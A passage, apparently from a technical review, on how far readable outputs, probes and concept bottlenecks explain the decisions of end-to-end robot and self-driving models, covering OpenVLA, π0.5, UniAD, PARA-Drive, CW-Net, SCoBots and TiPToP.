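They also found that a good reconstruction can omit information the robot needs. At OpenVLA's layer 16, the autoencoder captured 99.9% of the variation in the hidden state, but the robot failed every task when the researchers replaced the hidden state with this reconstruction. OpenVLA sorts each dimension of movement into one of 256 bins, so a small error can select the wrong bin, and the mistakes build up as the arm moves. π0.5, which produces continuous numbers, kept a success rate above 95% in the same test.

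Gentler edits to π0.5 changed how the arm moved without making it fail. Multiplying one action-expert feature by 1.5 made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher than usual on one task, and multiplying another made it lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher on a second task. The robot succeeded in all 50 trials. One of the two features came from the random comparison group, not the ranking. On a real Mobile ALOHA robot that had to approach red or yellow chips, suppressing features in the last layer left the gripper farther from the requested colour, but the researchers could not reliably control which colour it approached.

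*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports much better control over the choice of object. Its method groups several directions into one feature, because a quantity such as the gripper's position varies in more than one dimension. The researchers told a robot to put one of two objects in a basket, then edited the features of the noun in the instruction. In 60 trials with random object positions, the arm always reached for the other object, and it completed the task with that object in 93.3% of trials. Edits made with ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on the same data achieved 75.0%. Editing the noun's features can redirect the robot only if its choice of object depends on the noun, so this is good evidence that the model used the instruction in these scenes.

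The same study traced a π0.5 feature, active when the gripper had missed an object, back to its training data. The researchers retrained the model while ignoring the actions in demonstrations where the feature was strongly active, which removed 1.4% of the training signal. When they closed the gripper before a grasp, the robot took 12.9 seconds on average to reopen it, compared with 3.1 seconds before retraining and 4.3 seconds when the retraining ignored the same amount of random data instead. The model retrained without the feature-related actions still completed ordinary pick-and-place tasks in all 20 trials.

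### What a probe result supports

High probe accuracy is evidence that the requested object can be read from that layer in scenes like the ones tested, but not that the robot picked up the object because of the request. An experimenter can test for that causal link by editing the hidden state, but the edit has to reach every position through which the information can affect the action, as the failed edits to OpenVLA show.

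Probes can still help to monitor a robot. Lu and colleagues connected their OpenVLA probes to DIARC, a software system that reasons with symbolic statements. At each step, the simulator executes OpenVLA's action, while probes on two layers send statements such as on(bowl, plate) to DIARC. An operator can use these statements to follow the task, and can check them against the scene. But OpenVLA's action doesn't pass through DIARC, so the statements don't determine what the robot does.

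A robot model can encode a prohibition and still carry out the forbidden task. Srivastava and Aqlan gave OpenVLA instructions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". It carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs and stalled in the other 25. None of its fine-tuning instructions had contained a negation. A probe for the goal produced much the same output for "X" and "not X", but another probe detected the word "not" perfectly at layer 4 and with 76% balanced accuracy at layer 28. The negation was still detectable deep in the model, even though the model did the forbidden tasks about as often as it completed the same tasks when told to do them. Grant and colleagues saw the same behaviour in π0.5, which completed the forbidden task in 29 of 30 trials.

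The goal probe was useless as an alarm for forbidden tasks. It flagged all 95 violations but also all 25 runs in which the robot had stalled, so a rule that searched the instruction for "not" would have worked equally well. The probe did better when Srivastava and Aqlan changed the instruction partway through a task. The robot followed the new instruction only 35% of the time. When they compared runs with the same pair of tasks, the probe gave a higher alarm score to a run that ignored the change than to one that followed it 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe given only the camera image and the text of the instruction reached 87%, so access to the model's hidden states brought no detectable benefit.

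## UniAD and PARA-Drive: readable outputs beside the planner

Many driving researchers design their networks to output information that an engineer would otherwise have to look for with a probe. These networks have modules for detecting objects, mapping the road, predicting traffic and planning a path, much like the stages of a modular planner, but the researchers join the modules into one network and train them together. The resulting end-to-end policy also produces bounding boxes, maps and predictions that an engineer can read.

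The best-known example is UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it a "conceptual turning point" because it organised all these tasks around the final plan.

### What passes between UniAD's modules

UniAD first converts the images from six cameras into a bird's-eye view, a grid of 200 × 200 cells that reaches about 51 metres from the car in each direction. Each cell holds 256 unlabelled numbers. The tracking module searches this grid for road users and keeps a list of 256 numbers, called a query, for each one it finds. An output layer turns the query into a box with a position, size and heading, which people can read. The later modules mainly receive the query rather than the box.

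| Module | What a person can read | What later modules receive |
|---|---|---|
| Bird's-eye-view encoder | Nothing | The grid of unlabelled numbers |
| Tracking | A box and an identity number for each road user | A query for each road user, plus its estimated position |
| Mapping | Lanes, dividers, crossings and drivable area | A query for each map element |
| Motion forecasting | Six possible paths for each road user over six seconds | Queries for the road users and for the car itself |
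| Occupancy prediction | A map of the cells that will be occupied over the next two seconds | The same map |
| Planning | The car's path for the next three seconds | – |

Hu and colleagues chose to pass queries rather than boxes between modules because even a slight error in a box carries over to the next module. A query draws on a wider area of the grid, which can reduce the effect of such an error.

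The planner starts from the car's own query and a navigation command (left, right or straight on). It then uses attention to collect more information from the grid, and outputs a first version of the path. This direct connection to the grid bypasses every readable output. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the tracker missed a car that was approaching a junction at high speed, and also a stationary car nearby. The planner's attention was strong at both places anyway. Hu and colleagues present this as robustness, and for safety it may well be an advantage. For an inspector, it means that the list of detected objects can omit the very car that UniAD is reacting to. (The attention map alone doesn't establish that either car changed the path.)

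### The one readable link

The occupancy map is different, because UniAD uses it directly to correct the path. If τ̂ is the planner's first path, UniAD looks for the path τ that minimises

f(τ) = ‖τ − τ̂‖² + 5 Σₜ D(τₜ, Ôₜ)

The first term keeps the new path close to the original. Ôₜ is the predicted occupancy map for time t, and D grows as the path gets closer to occupied cells. An engineer who has logged τ̂ and the maps can recompute the correction, or clear one cell and see how the path moves. This is a strict interface like a modular planner's, but it covers only the last adjustment.

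The correction also had a fault. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, compared UniAD's paths with and without it. With the correction, the rate of collisions with other road users fell from 0.62% to 0.51%, but the rate for the kerb rose from 1.72% to 7.83%. This happened because the formula penalises closeness to occupied cells but has no term for the edge of the road. As with Uber's rule about tracking history, people could find the fault by reading the design.

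### Taking the connections apart

Hu and colleagues' own tests suggested that the connections between modules were important. The full UniAD had a collision rate of 0.43%, compared with 0.77% for a planner trained without the other tasks and 0.94% for a version with the same tasks in separate branches.

In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion after removing and adding connections in UniAD one at a time. They measured path error, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's over the next three seconds. Removing the connection from mapping to motion forecasting, together with the occupancy correction, cut path error from 0.83 to 0.53 metres and the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.13%. The map queries had been noisy, and the correction tended to produce zigzag paths near groups of objects. Li and colleagues had found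 that the correction slightly reduced collisions, but the two teams scored collisions differently. Most other connections Weng and colleagues tried made little difference or made planning worse.

They also tested the planner without the bird's-eye-view grid, so that it had to rely on one other module. With only the navigation command, its path error was 4.66 metres and its collision rate was 5.88%. The table shows how much each module's output improved on those figures, in readable form and as queries.

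| Module connected to the planner | Readable output: path error | Readable output: collisions | Queries: path error | Queries: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion forecasting | 1.10 m | 0.97% | 0.54 m | 0.14% |
| Mapping | 1.59 m | 1.22% | 0.58 m | 0.20% |
| Occupancy prediction | 3.26 m | 1.85% | 0.78 m | 0.38% |

This is one of the few direct measurements of how much a readable interface worsens planning, and the effect looks large. With motion forecasting, for example, the readable version has twice the path error and seven times the collision rate. But the comparison puts readable outputs at a disadvantage. A modular planner would receive the boxes and the map together, along with the car's speed. This planner had no speed reading, and a drawing of the lanes doesn't show speed, whereas the queries come from a series of images and may well contain it. Giving the planner the car's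 speed, which is also readable, could therefore close some of the gap.

### Planning from the shared features

Weng and colleagues' final design, PARA-Drive, removes all the connections between modules. Mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy prediction and planning run side by side, and each takes what it needs from the bird's-eye-view grid:

h = e(o), s = m(h), a = c(h, l)

Here h is the grid, s stands for all the readable outputs, a is the path and l is the navigation command. The path formula contains h but not s, so the planner does not take the readable outputs as input. PARA-Drive had a lower path error (0.56 metres) and collision rate (0.17%) than UniAD, and its detections and maps were about as accurate.

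The readable modules still matter during training because their errors help adjust the encoder e, so the grid holds information about roads and traffic that the planner can use. When Weng and colleagues trained the planner without the occupancy task, collisions rose from 0.20% to 0.64%, and without motion forecasting they rose to 0.60%. Leaving out mapping barely affected collisions and slightly improved the path error, but the share of planned points in the wrong lane rose from 1.2% to 3.0%.

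Separate branches may have done so badly in Hu and colleagues' test because UniAD's training recipe freezes the encoder before it starts training the planner, so planning errors never improve the grid. PARA-Drive trains the grid for all the tasks at once.

After training, PARA-Drive can drive with the other modules switched off, which makes it 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. An engineer can turn them on, or run them less often, for a display or a safety check. Weng and colleagues say that the speed comes without any loss of interpretability, which is true in the sense that the same maps and boxes are available on request. But if the car drives the same path with the map switched off, the map cannot be part of the reason for that path.

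Suppose the screen shows a pedestrian in the right place, but the planned path runs through her. In the Uber car, investigators could read the predicted path that the planner had used, so they could tell whether the prediction was wrong or the planner had responded badly to a correct one. In PARA-Drive, a correct box shows only that the grid contained enough information to locate the pedestrian, not that the planner used it. The planner can also produce a sensible path when the box is missing.

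The side outputs could still serve as a check. For example, a separate, fully readable rule might reject any path that crosses a detected pedestrian. However, the detector and the planner share one grid, so both could miss an object that is absent from it.

### A planner that sees no images

UniAD's and PARA-Drive's results come from open-loop tests on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 short recordings from Boston and Singapore. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) showed that these tests can be misleading. Their network, AD-MLP, takes only 21 numbers as input: the car's position and heading at four past moments, its velocity and acceleration, and the navigation command. It receives no camera images, yet by the scoring then in use, its path error was lower than that of every camera-based network they compared it with.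 Zhai and colleagues call it an "impractical toy" that could not drive on a real road.

The scoring was unreliable. Research teams averaged the errors in different ways, and Weng and colleagues found that under UniAD's method even the human drivers' recorded paths "collided" 0.38% of the time. The method ignored the car's heading and divided the road into half-metre cells, so it registered contact with objects that the car had passed safely. They corrected these faults and retrained AD-MLP, because correct answers had leaked into the released version's training. They then rescored the networks on all the recordings and, separately, on 686 moments with turns or lane changes.

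| Network | Path error, all | Collisions, all | Path error, turns and lane changes | Collisions, turns and lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | 0.56 m | 0.20% | 0.94 m | 0.94% |
| UniAD | 0.83 m | 0.40% | 0.99 m | 0.15% |
| PARA-Drive | 0.56 m | 0.17% | 0.91 m | 0.14% |
| PARA-Drive with the car's motion data | 0.49 m | 0.13% | 0.70 m | 0.05% |

On the full set, AD-MLP has a lower path error and a lower collision rate than UniAD. In turns and lane changes its path error is still lower, and only its higher collision rate shows that it cannot detect other cars. The collision counts are small. Three seconds ahead, AD-MLP's path hits something in about 25 of the 686 cases and UniAD's in about 5.

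Li and colleagues trace AD-MLP's success to the data. The car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, so the best guess is usually that it will carry on as before. In their scoring, a rule that continues at the current speed had an average path error of 0.83 metres. UniAD's error was 1.03 metres without data on the car's own motion, 0.66 when the grid encoder received that data, and 0.46 when the planner received it as well. A team could easily have credited the improvement to better perception.

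They then changed the inputs to VAD, a network similar to UniAD whose planner receives the car's speed. When they replaced all the camera images with blank ones, VAD's detection and mapping scores fell to zero, but its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the images alone and set the speed input to zero, the detections and maps stayed as good as before, but the path error rose to 6.16 metres.

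The blank-image result is more informative than the speed result, because any planner should plan a much shorter path when its input speed is zero. But VAD planned nearly the same paths whether its detections were good or absent, so its display gave little insight into why it chose them. The shortcut is an example of the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues described. VAD did make some use of its cameras, since blank images raised its collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54% and its kerb collision rate from 2.47% to 3.71%.

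### What closed-loop tests add

Neither the UniAD paper nor the PARA-Drive paper reports a closed-loop test. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this, and *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points it out for UniAD. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five networks, including AD-MLP, in closed loop on real traffic scenes rebuilt in a simulator. It reports that AD-MLP completed 1% of the scenarios, with a driving score of 29, the lowest of the five. TCP, which uses a camera, completed only 10%.

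AD-MLP also had the highest path error in *DriveE2E*'s open-loop test. The test's recordings cover a wider range of manoeuvres than nuScenes does, so assuming that the car will carry on as before works less well. *DriveE2E* concludes that open-loop tests are informative when the scenarios are hard enough, and Weng and colleagues make a similar point about the turns and lane changes in their tests. Both still consider closed-loop tests necessary.

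*UniTeD* (2026) also reports better planning from a network trained jointly on perception and planning than from a version that keeps the two separate. It attributes the improvement to less information loss and fewer accumulated errors. Its evidence includes results on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark.

A good closed-loop score would show that a network uses its cameras well enough to drive, but the network could do that without using any of the boxes it displays. To test whether it uses a particular box, an experimenter has to remove the object from the scene, or its query from the network, and see whether the path changes.

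### What the companies say

Developers disagree about how much readable structure a car needs. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy concedes that the company's old modular software was "so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla gave it up because "codifying human values was really difficult". According to Teslarati, he argues that a network can learn subtle value judgements from examples of real driving.

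Wayve, a London company, licenses its end-to-end system to carmakers. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Reuters reporter Shirouzu in 2026 that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee. The Uber car's rules about pedestrians away from crosswalks are a fair example. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, adds that the company can enter a new city without first mapping it and writing code for its quirks. Eiichi Akashi, technology chief at Nissan, a Wayve customer, regards Wayve's technology as the most advanced but finds it hard to look inside and "see how it makes decisions".

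Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in about a dozen US cities, also trains its network end to end, but divides it into three large modules. Its researcher Dragomir Anguelov says "end-to-end" describes how a company trains a network, so the network can still have modules. One of Waymo's modules identifies individual objects, and engineers can test its perception by comparing its output with what was really in the scene. But the module also passes on unlabelled features, so a correct list of objects doesn't fully explain what the car does next. Waymo told Shirouzu that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale", and it keeps a rule-based layer as well.

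*Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a similar compromise at General Motors, where the path generator receives readable tracks and maps along with unlabelled features from the shared encoder. Agarwal, who directs GM's onboard autonomy work, says the readable outputs make the car's behaviour explainable to engineers and regulators. The design doesn't guarantee this, because the path generator can rely on the unlabelled features instead, much as UniAD's planner can rely on the grid. GM's guardrails offer firmer assurance because they enforce physical limits, drivable space and safety margins on the finished path, however the network produced it. But they depend on accurate perception, and UniAD's kerb collisions show that such a correction can fail when it leaves something out.

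Major (2025), chief executive of the Hyundai-backed robotaxi company Motional, objects in *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models* that purely end-to-end systems "don't give engineers enough introspection into what's happening". Major thinks such systems can reach perhaps 80 to 95% of a solution, which is not enough to remove the driver. Motional instead uses a small number of large models so that its engineers can tell which part of the system caused a problem. Major gives no test results for this claim.

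## CW-Net: a planner made to decide through named concepts

Motional has also tested a planner that must use named concepts to choose its path. Engineers at Motional and researchers at MIT replaced the last layer of an experimental Motional planner with a module called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). CW-Net scores each possible path using only its scores for concepts such as "close to cyclist", whereas UniAD's planner can choose a path without using the boxes on its display. The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described CW-Net, and *Nature* published a later version in September 2026.

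### Concept bottlenecks

CW-Net adapts a design that *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested on images. The design has two parts:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

Here x is an image, c is a list of concept scores and y is the answer. In one test, g estimated 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and f used them to choose among 200 species. In another, g estimated ten clinical signs from a knee X-ray, and f used them to grade the severity of arthritis. Both models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. A person can also edit the scores by hand, for example to change the wing colour from brown to red, and see whether the answer changes.

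There are several ways to train the two parts, as *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains. Engineers can train g and f separately, with f learning from the true concept labels. They can also train g first and then train f on its output, or train both at once by minimising

(error in y) + λ · (error in c)

The weight λ determines how much the concept labels count. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used 0.01 for birds and 1 for X-rays, and warns that results depend heavily on this choice. When λ is small, the labels constrain g less, so the concept scores can more easily carry whatever information helps f.

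### Replacing the planner's last layer

Motional's planner doesn't receive camera images. A separate perception module gives it a description of the scene, s, which covers the car, the other road users, the map and the route. The planner is therefore one learned stage of a modular system. In its original form, it works as follows:

1. A generator G uses s to propose several candidate paths, τ₁ to τₖ.
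2. An encoder H turns s into a hidden state h.
3. Another encoder, E, combines h with each path τᵢ to give a hidden state zᵢ.
4. A reward layer R gives each path a score, R(zᵢ), which is higher the more the path resembles human driving. The car follows the path with the highest score.

The team trained this planner on 80 hours of human driving. To make CW-Net, they replaced R(zᵢ) with

R′(C(zᵢ))

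The classifier C turns zᵢ into one score per concept, and the new reward layer R′ turns those scores into a reward for the path. Kenny and colleagues froze G, H and E and trained C and R′ together. C learned from labels for types of driving scenario, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". R′ learned to give higher rewards to the paths that the original planner had chosen.

Suppose there are two candidate paths, one that drives on and one that stops. C scores "approaching stopped vehicle" at 0.6 for driving on and 0.7 for stopping, and R′ doubles this score. The rewards are 1.2 and 1.4, so the car stops. A dashboard shows the concept scores for the chosen path as percentages, here 70%.

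Tomov, a Motional engineer who worked on CW-Net, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the planner acts only on these concepts, which makes the explanations "causally faithful". This is true of the choice between candidates, because R′ receives only the concept scores. But G proposes the candidates from s without using the concepts, so if every candidate brakes, the car will brake regardless of C's output. The explanation also applies only to the modified planner. The original might have chosen the same path for a different reason, because its reward layer could use anything in zᵢ.

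### Good driving with poor labels

Kenny and colleagues compared CW-Net with the original planner in closed-loop simulations on nuPlan, a driving benchmark. The original planner was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge but slightly weak at starting from a stop. CW-Net's results were within 1% of the original's on every measure, and Tomov gives the same figure for the *Nature* version.

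The concept labels were much less reliable. The preprint reports a mean accuracy of 54% and an F1 score of 0.31 on held-out data. C found about three quarters of the cases in which a concept applied (77% recall), but more than three quarters of its detections were wrong (23% precision). MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* says that training on 130 million labelled examples lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately. However, The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the *Nature* version's supplementary results still show classification errors.

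The planner can drive as well as before, even though the labels it decides through are so often wrong, because R′ only has to reproduce the old planner's choices. It can do this as long as the concept scores contain enough information about which path to prefer, whether or not that information matches the concepts' names.

### Concept leakage

When a concept score carries information that its name doesn't suggest, researchers call it leakage. For example, suppose a cyclist is nearby in half of all scenes, and the car should stop in half of the scenes with a cyclist and half of those without. Knowing whether there is a cyclist then says nothing about whether to stop. But a classifier could learn to output these scores for "close to cyclist":

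| Scene | Car should drive on | Car should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist nearby | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| No cyclist | 0.01 | 0.09 |

If a score above 0.5 means "yes", the classifier is right about the cyclist every time. The next layer can still read the correct action from the second decimal place. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

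where I is the information that one quantity gives about another, C is the true concept, Ĉ is its score and Y is the correct answer. In the example, the true concept gives 0 bits about whether to stop, and the score gives 1 bit, which settles the question.

High concept accuracy therefore can't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is difficult to detect because it doesn't directly affect a model's performance. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* traces leakage to soft scores, which can take any value between no and yes. CW-Net uses soft scores. It also trains both parts at once, like the models in which researchers first demonstrated leakage.

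CW-Net's design also seems to need information beyond the labels. A scenario label describes a moment of driving, and all the candidate paths at that moment share the same scene. If C gave each path the scene's correct label with full confidence, they would all get the same reward, and the planner would have no basis for choosing. The planner has to choose using differences in score between paths, such as 0.6 and 0.7 in the earlier example, and the labels don't determine what those differences mean. The stopping path may score higher on "approaching stopped vehicle" because human drivers usually stopped in the scenes with that label, in which case the score partly measures how much a path looks like braking.

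The dashboard can hide some of these differences. In the preprint's formulas, R′ receives raw scores (logits), while the driver sees percentages. Under the usual conversion, logits of −5 and −10 become 0.7% and 0.005%, which both look like "no" to the driver. For a reward layer that takes logits as input, the two scores are 5 apart, the same gap as between 50% and 99.3%.

Researchers have several ways to test for leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* describes a test that keeps only concepts known to be irrelevant to the task and checks how well the model can still answer. It also trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, then compares their performance. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best achievable from the true concepts. It adds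 that correcting a leaky model's concepts by hand can make its answers worse. In the cyclist example, changing 0.91 to 1 would erase the hint about whether to stop.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) replaces an agent's concept estimates with the true values from the environment. If the agent's performance falls sharply, it was probably relying on other information in the estimates. CW-Net would probably do badly on this test, because the true scenario label is the same for every candidate path.

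A low leakage score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes two scores, one for the extra information that concepts carry about the task and one for the extra information they carry about each other. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both to four designs. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.0523 for task information, and a design called ECBM scored 0.0017. ECBM's score was low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts, like PARA-Drive's side outputs, don't need to carry extra information.

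Training can reduce leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalizes information that the concepts carry about the input, while preserving what they carry about the answer. This greatly reduced leakage and improved accuracy across six kinds of concept bottleneck and three image benchmarks. Other designs let some information bypass the concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that forcing these to rely on the concepts alone can make them substantially worse at the task. It is therefore hard to know how well CW-Net would drive if each score carried only the information its name suggests. The 1% figure is good evidence that the extra layer does little harm to the driving, but it doesn't show that the named concepts are enough to drive with.

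### Three tests with a real car

Kenny and colleagues also ran CW-Net in a Motional test car on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat behind the wheel, and the dashboard showed the objects the perception module had detected, the planned path and the concept percentages. In each of three situations, the driver had a plausible but wrong idea of why the car stopped.

The car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up area, and the driver thought the area was the reason. The dashboard showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver manually drove the car away from them and switched self-driving back on. The score fell and the car started to move.

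This is reasonable evidence that the parked cars mattered, although moving the car may have changed more than its distance from them. But the test isn't evidence that CW-Net's explanations are faithful, because it used a variant in which the concept classifier ran alongside the planner and its scores didn't feed into the decision. The display was still a correct guide to what to test, as a good heat map might be.

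Elsewhere, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. The researchers removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place. They measured the distance between the two runs' curves over time, where 0 means identical curves. The distance was 1.12 for the concept score and 1.6 for the car's speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events.

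Removing the cone showed that the driver was wrong. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle, and that the explanation was faithful even though it was false about the road. This distinction is sound, since a wrong classification that makes a planner brake is still the true cause of the braking, and an engineer needs to know about it.

However, the experiment doesn't fully establish that this is what happened. The displayed score belongs to the chosen path, and it may have been high partly because that path stopped. The researchers could check this by looking at the same concept's score for the paths the planner rejected. They could also give every candidate path an equal score for "approaching stopped vehicle", recompute the rewards, and see whether the planner still chose to stop. This would be easy, because R′ receives only the concept scores.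 Even if this test confirmed the cause, it wouldn't reveal what in the scene triggered the label. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can't explain why it finds a scene similar to its training examples of a concept.

In the last test, the driver switched on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe while approaching a cyclist. The car stopped every time and appeared to handle cyclists well, but its score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. The driver gradually noticed the low score and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds.

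A later analysis showed that this caution was justified. The perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate rule-based safety system overruled the planner and stopped the car.

The dashboard alone couldn't have shown this, because the rule-based system was outside the planner and had no concepts on the display. The low score could mean that the planner had no usable information about the cyclist, or that the information was in zᵢ but C failed to detect it. The classifier was too unreliable for the driver to tell which. But the driver could see from the dashboard that the car was stopping for a cyclist that didn't show up in the planner's concepts. Uber's log made similar comparisons possible after the Tempe crash, but this driver could make one during the test.

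### Whether the explanations help people

Kenny and colleagues recreated the three situations in an online study of 120 people to see whether others would draw the same conclusions as the driver. One group saw CW-Net's explanations and the other saw generic ones, so that both had a similar amount to take in. Everyone then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a difference of 1.58 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is very large for a study of this kind.

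The result shows that people believed the explanations. But a false explanation that sounded equally plausible might have lowered the ratings just as much, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations were faithful. If leakage made a concept score misleading, people would probably trust it anyway.

The studies in the *Nature* version tested whether people could predict what the car would do, which is a more useful question. According to The Rundown, one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another, with 99 participants, compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. The explanations improved people's predictions, including during surprising events. Comparing them with speed and steering information is fairer than comparing them with generic text, because speed and steering are also real clues to what a car will do next.

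The 99-person study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, where a person was driving the car manually, so the concept scores weren't controlling it. No one has yet shown that CW-Net reduces crashes. The Rundown reports that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, and that the researchers call the system a proof of concept, tested in a limited set of scenarios with one type of planner.

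### The wrong paddle in Pong

A concept score is less likely to contain hidden extra information if a fixed formula computes it. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built game-playing agents this way and found a fault in Pong that researchers had overlooked.

Agents called SCoBots start from a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour. Fixed functions then compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. Reinforcement learning trains a small network to choose actions from these quantities, and the researchers then convert the network into a decision tree. Each branch compares a named quantity with a threshold. In a skiing game, for example, one agent turned right because the horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels. The tree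 itself plays the game, so the path through its branches is the actual reason for each move.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. One agent's tree showed that the agent positioned its paddle based on the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

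Delfosse and colleagues tested this by making the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play. Ordinary networks trained on the screen image failed in the same way, although their heat maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. Inspecting the readable agent had therefore led to an experiment that revealed the same weakness in unreadable ones.

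The paddle-position concept contained only the paddle's position, so this isn't leakage. The agent relied on an accurate concept that happened to correlate with the right one, like the driving network that braked in response to the brake light. The bottleneck made the mistake easy to see and correct. The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, and the new agents could play Pong whether or not the opponent was visible.

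The same repair might not work in CW-Net. If an engineer deleted one of its concepts, the scores for the other concepts could still carry some of the deleted concept's information, and R′ could learn to use those scores instead.

SCoBots did at least as well as the image-based networks on all nine Atari games in the study, and better on five. But the comparison favoured them, because people had chosen which concepts to keep and added extra rewards in some games. In the skiing game, the agents reached human scores with these rewards and did worse than random play without them. Converting the policy into a tree made the choice of concepts more important. Without the precomputed relations, the trees did worse on six games and the neural versions on only one, because a network can compute distances itself.

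The agents also had almost perfect information about the objects, because the researchers read it from the game's memory instead of detecting the objects in the image. When they simulated a detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, the neural versions still learned comparable policies on every game except *Kangaroo*. Performance fell when they replaced the memory readings with a detector that had learned without labels. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) later described agents of this kind in which every component is learned. Accurate object detection still wouldn't be enough for a game like *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the agent also has to represent the walls of a maze. Delfosse and colleagues leave such concepts to future work.

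## TiPToP and π0.5: a modular and an end-to-end robot on the same tasks

SCoBots took their list of objects from a game's memory, but a robot has to find objects in camera images. TiPToP does this with pretrained networks, then searches for a plan and computes the arm's whole movement from it. Shen and colleagues built it without any robot training data. They compared it with π0.5-DROID, a version of π0.5 trained on 350 hours of demonstrations on DROID, a standard robot set-up. Both systems used this set-up in the comparison.

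### One instruction, stage by stage

In one TiPToP run, the instruction was "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray". The table held two trays, two packets of peanut butter crackers, three other snacks, and a Sprite can that blocked every grasp on the left packet. The arm moved to a fixed position, took one pair of images with its wrist camera, and took no more after that. TiPToP's *System Implementation Details* includes the run's records.

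| Stage | How it works | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | A network, FoundationStereo | The distance to each point in the image |
| Grasps | A network, M2T2 | Possible gripper positions on the trays, the can and one packet, each with a confidence |
| Objects and goal | A vision-language model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | A name and a box for each object, and the goal: On(right crackers, right tray) and On(left crackers, left tray) |
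| Outlines | A network, SAM 2 | The pixels that belong to each of the eight objects |
| Shapes | A geometric rule, the convex hull | A solid 3D shape for each object |
| Plan | Search and optimisation, cuTAMP | Candidate plans, and the constraints that each one failed |
| Motion | A motion planner, cuRobo | Timed joint positions for each named step |

The planner first listed sequences of steps without working out any positions. Plan 1 served the right packet and then the left, and plan 2 reversed the order. Plan 9 served the right packet, moved the can to another part of the table, and then served the left packet.

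For each plan it tried, the planner created 256 versions with different grasps, placements and arm positions, and adjusted them all at once to satisfy constraints such as avoiding collisions. No version of plan 1 or 2 satisfied the constraints, but 28 versions of plan 9 did. The motion planner then tried these in order. The first four failed at the reach for the left packet, and the fifth gave a complete movement in 13 segments.

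The log lists an error in the gripper's position as the reason for rejecting plans 1 and 2, without any reference to the can. An engineer can still work out that the can was the obstacle, because plan 9 is plan 1 with two extra steps that move the can. The planner in effect ran an intervention on its own model of the table. The arm then followed the plan this search produced, so the records contain the actual reason it picked up a can that nobody had mentioned.

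Four of the seven stages are networks, however, so the records contain their outputs but not the reasons for them. The log doesn't show how Gemini picked the right two packets from among Goldfish, Cheez-Its and nuts, or why M2T2 proposed no grasps for one of them. For that packet, the planner fell back on a simple rule for generating grasps.

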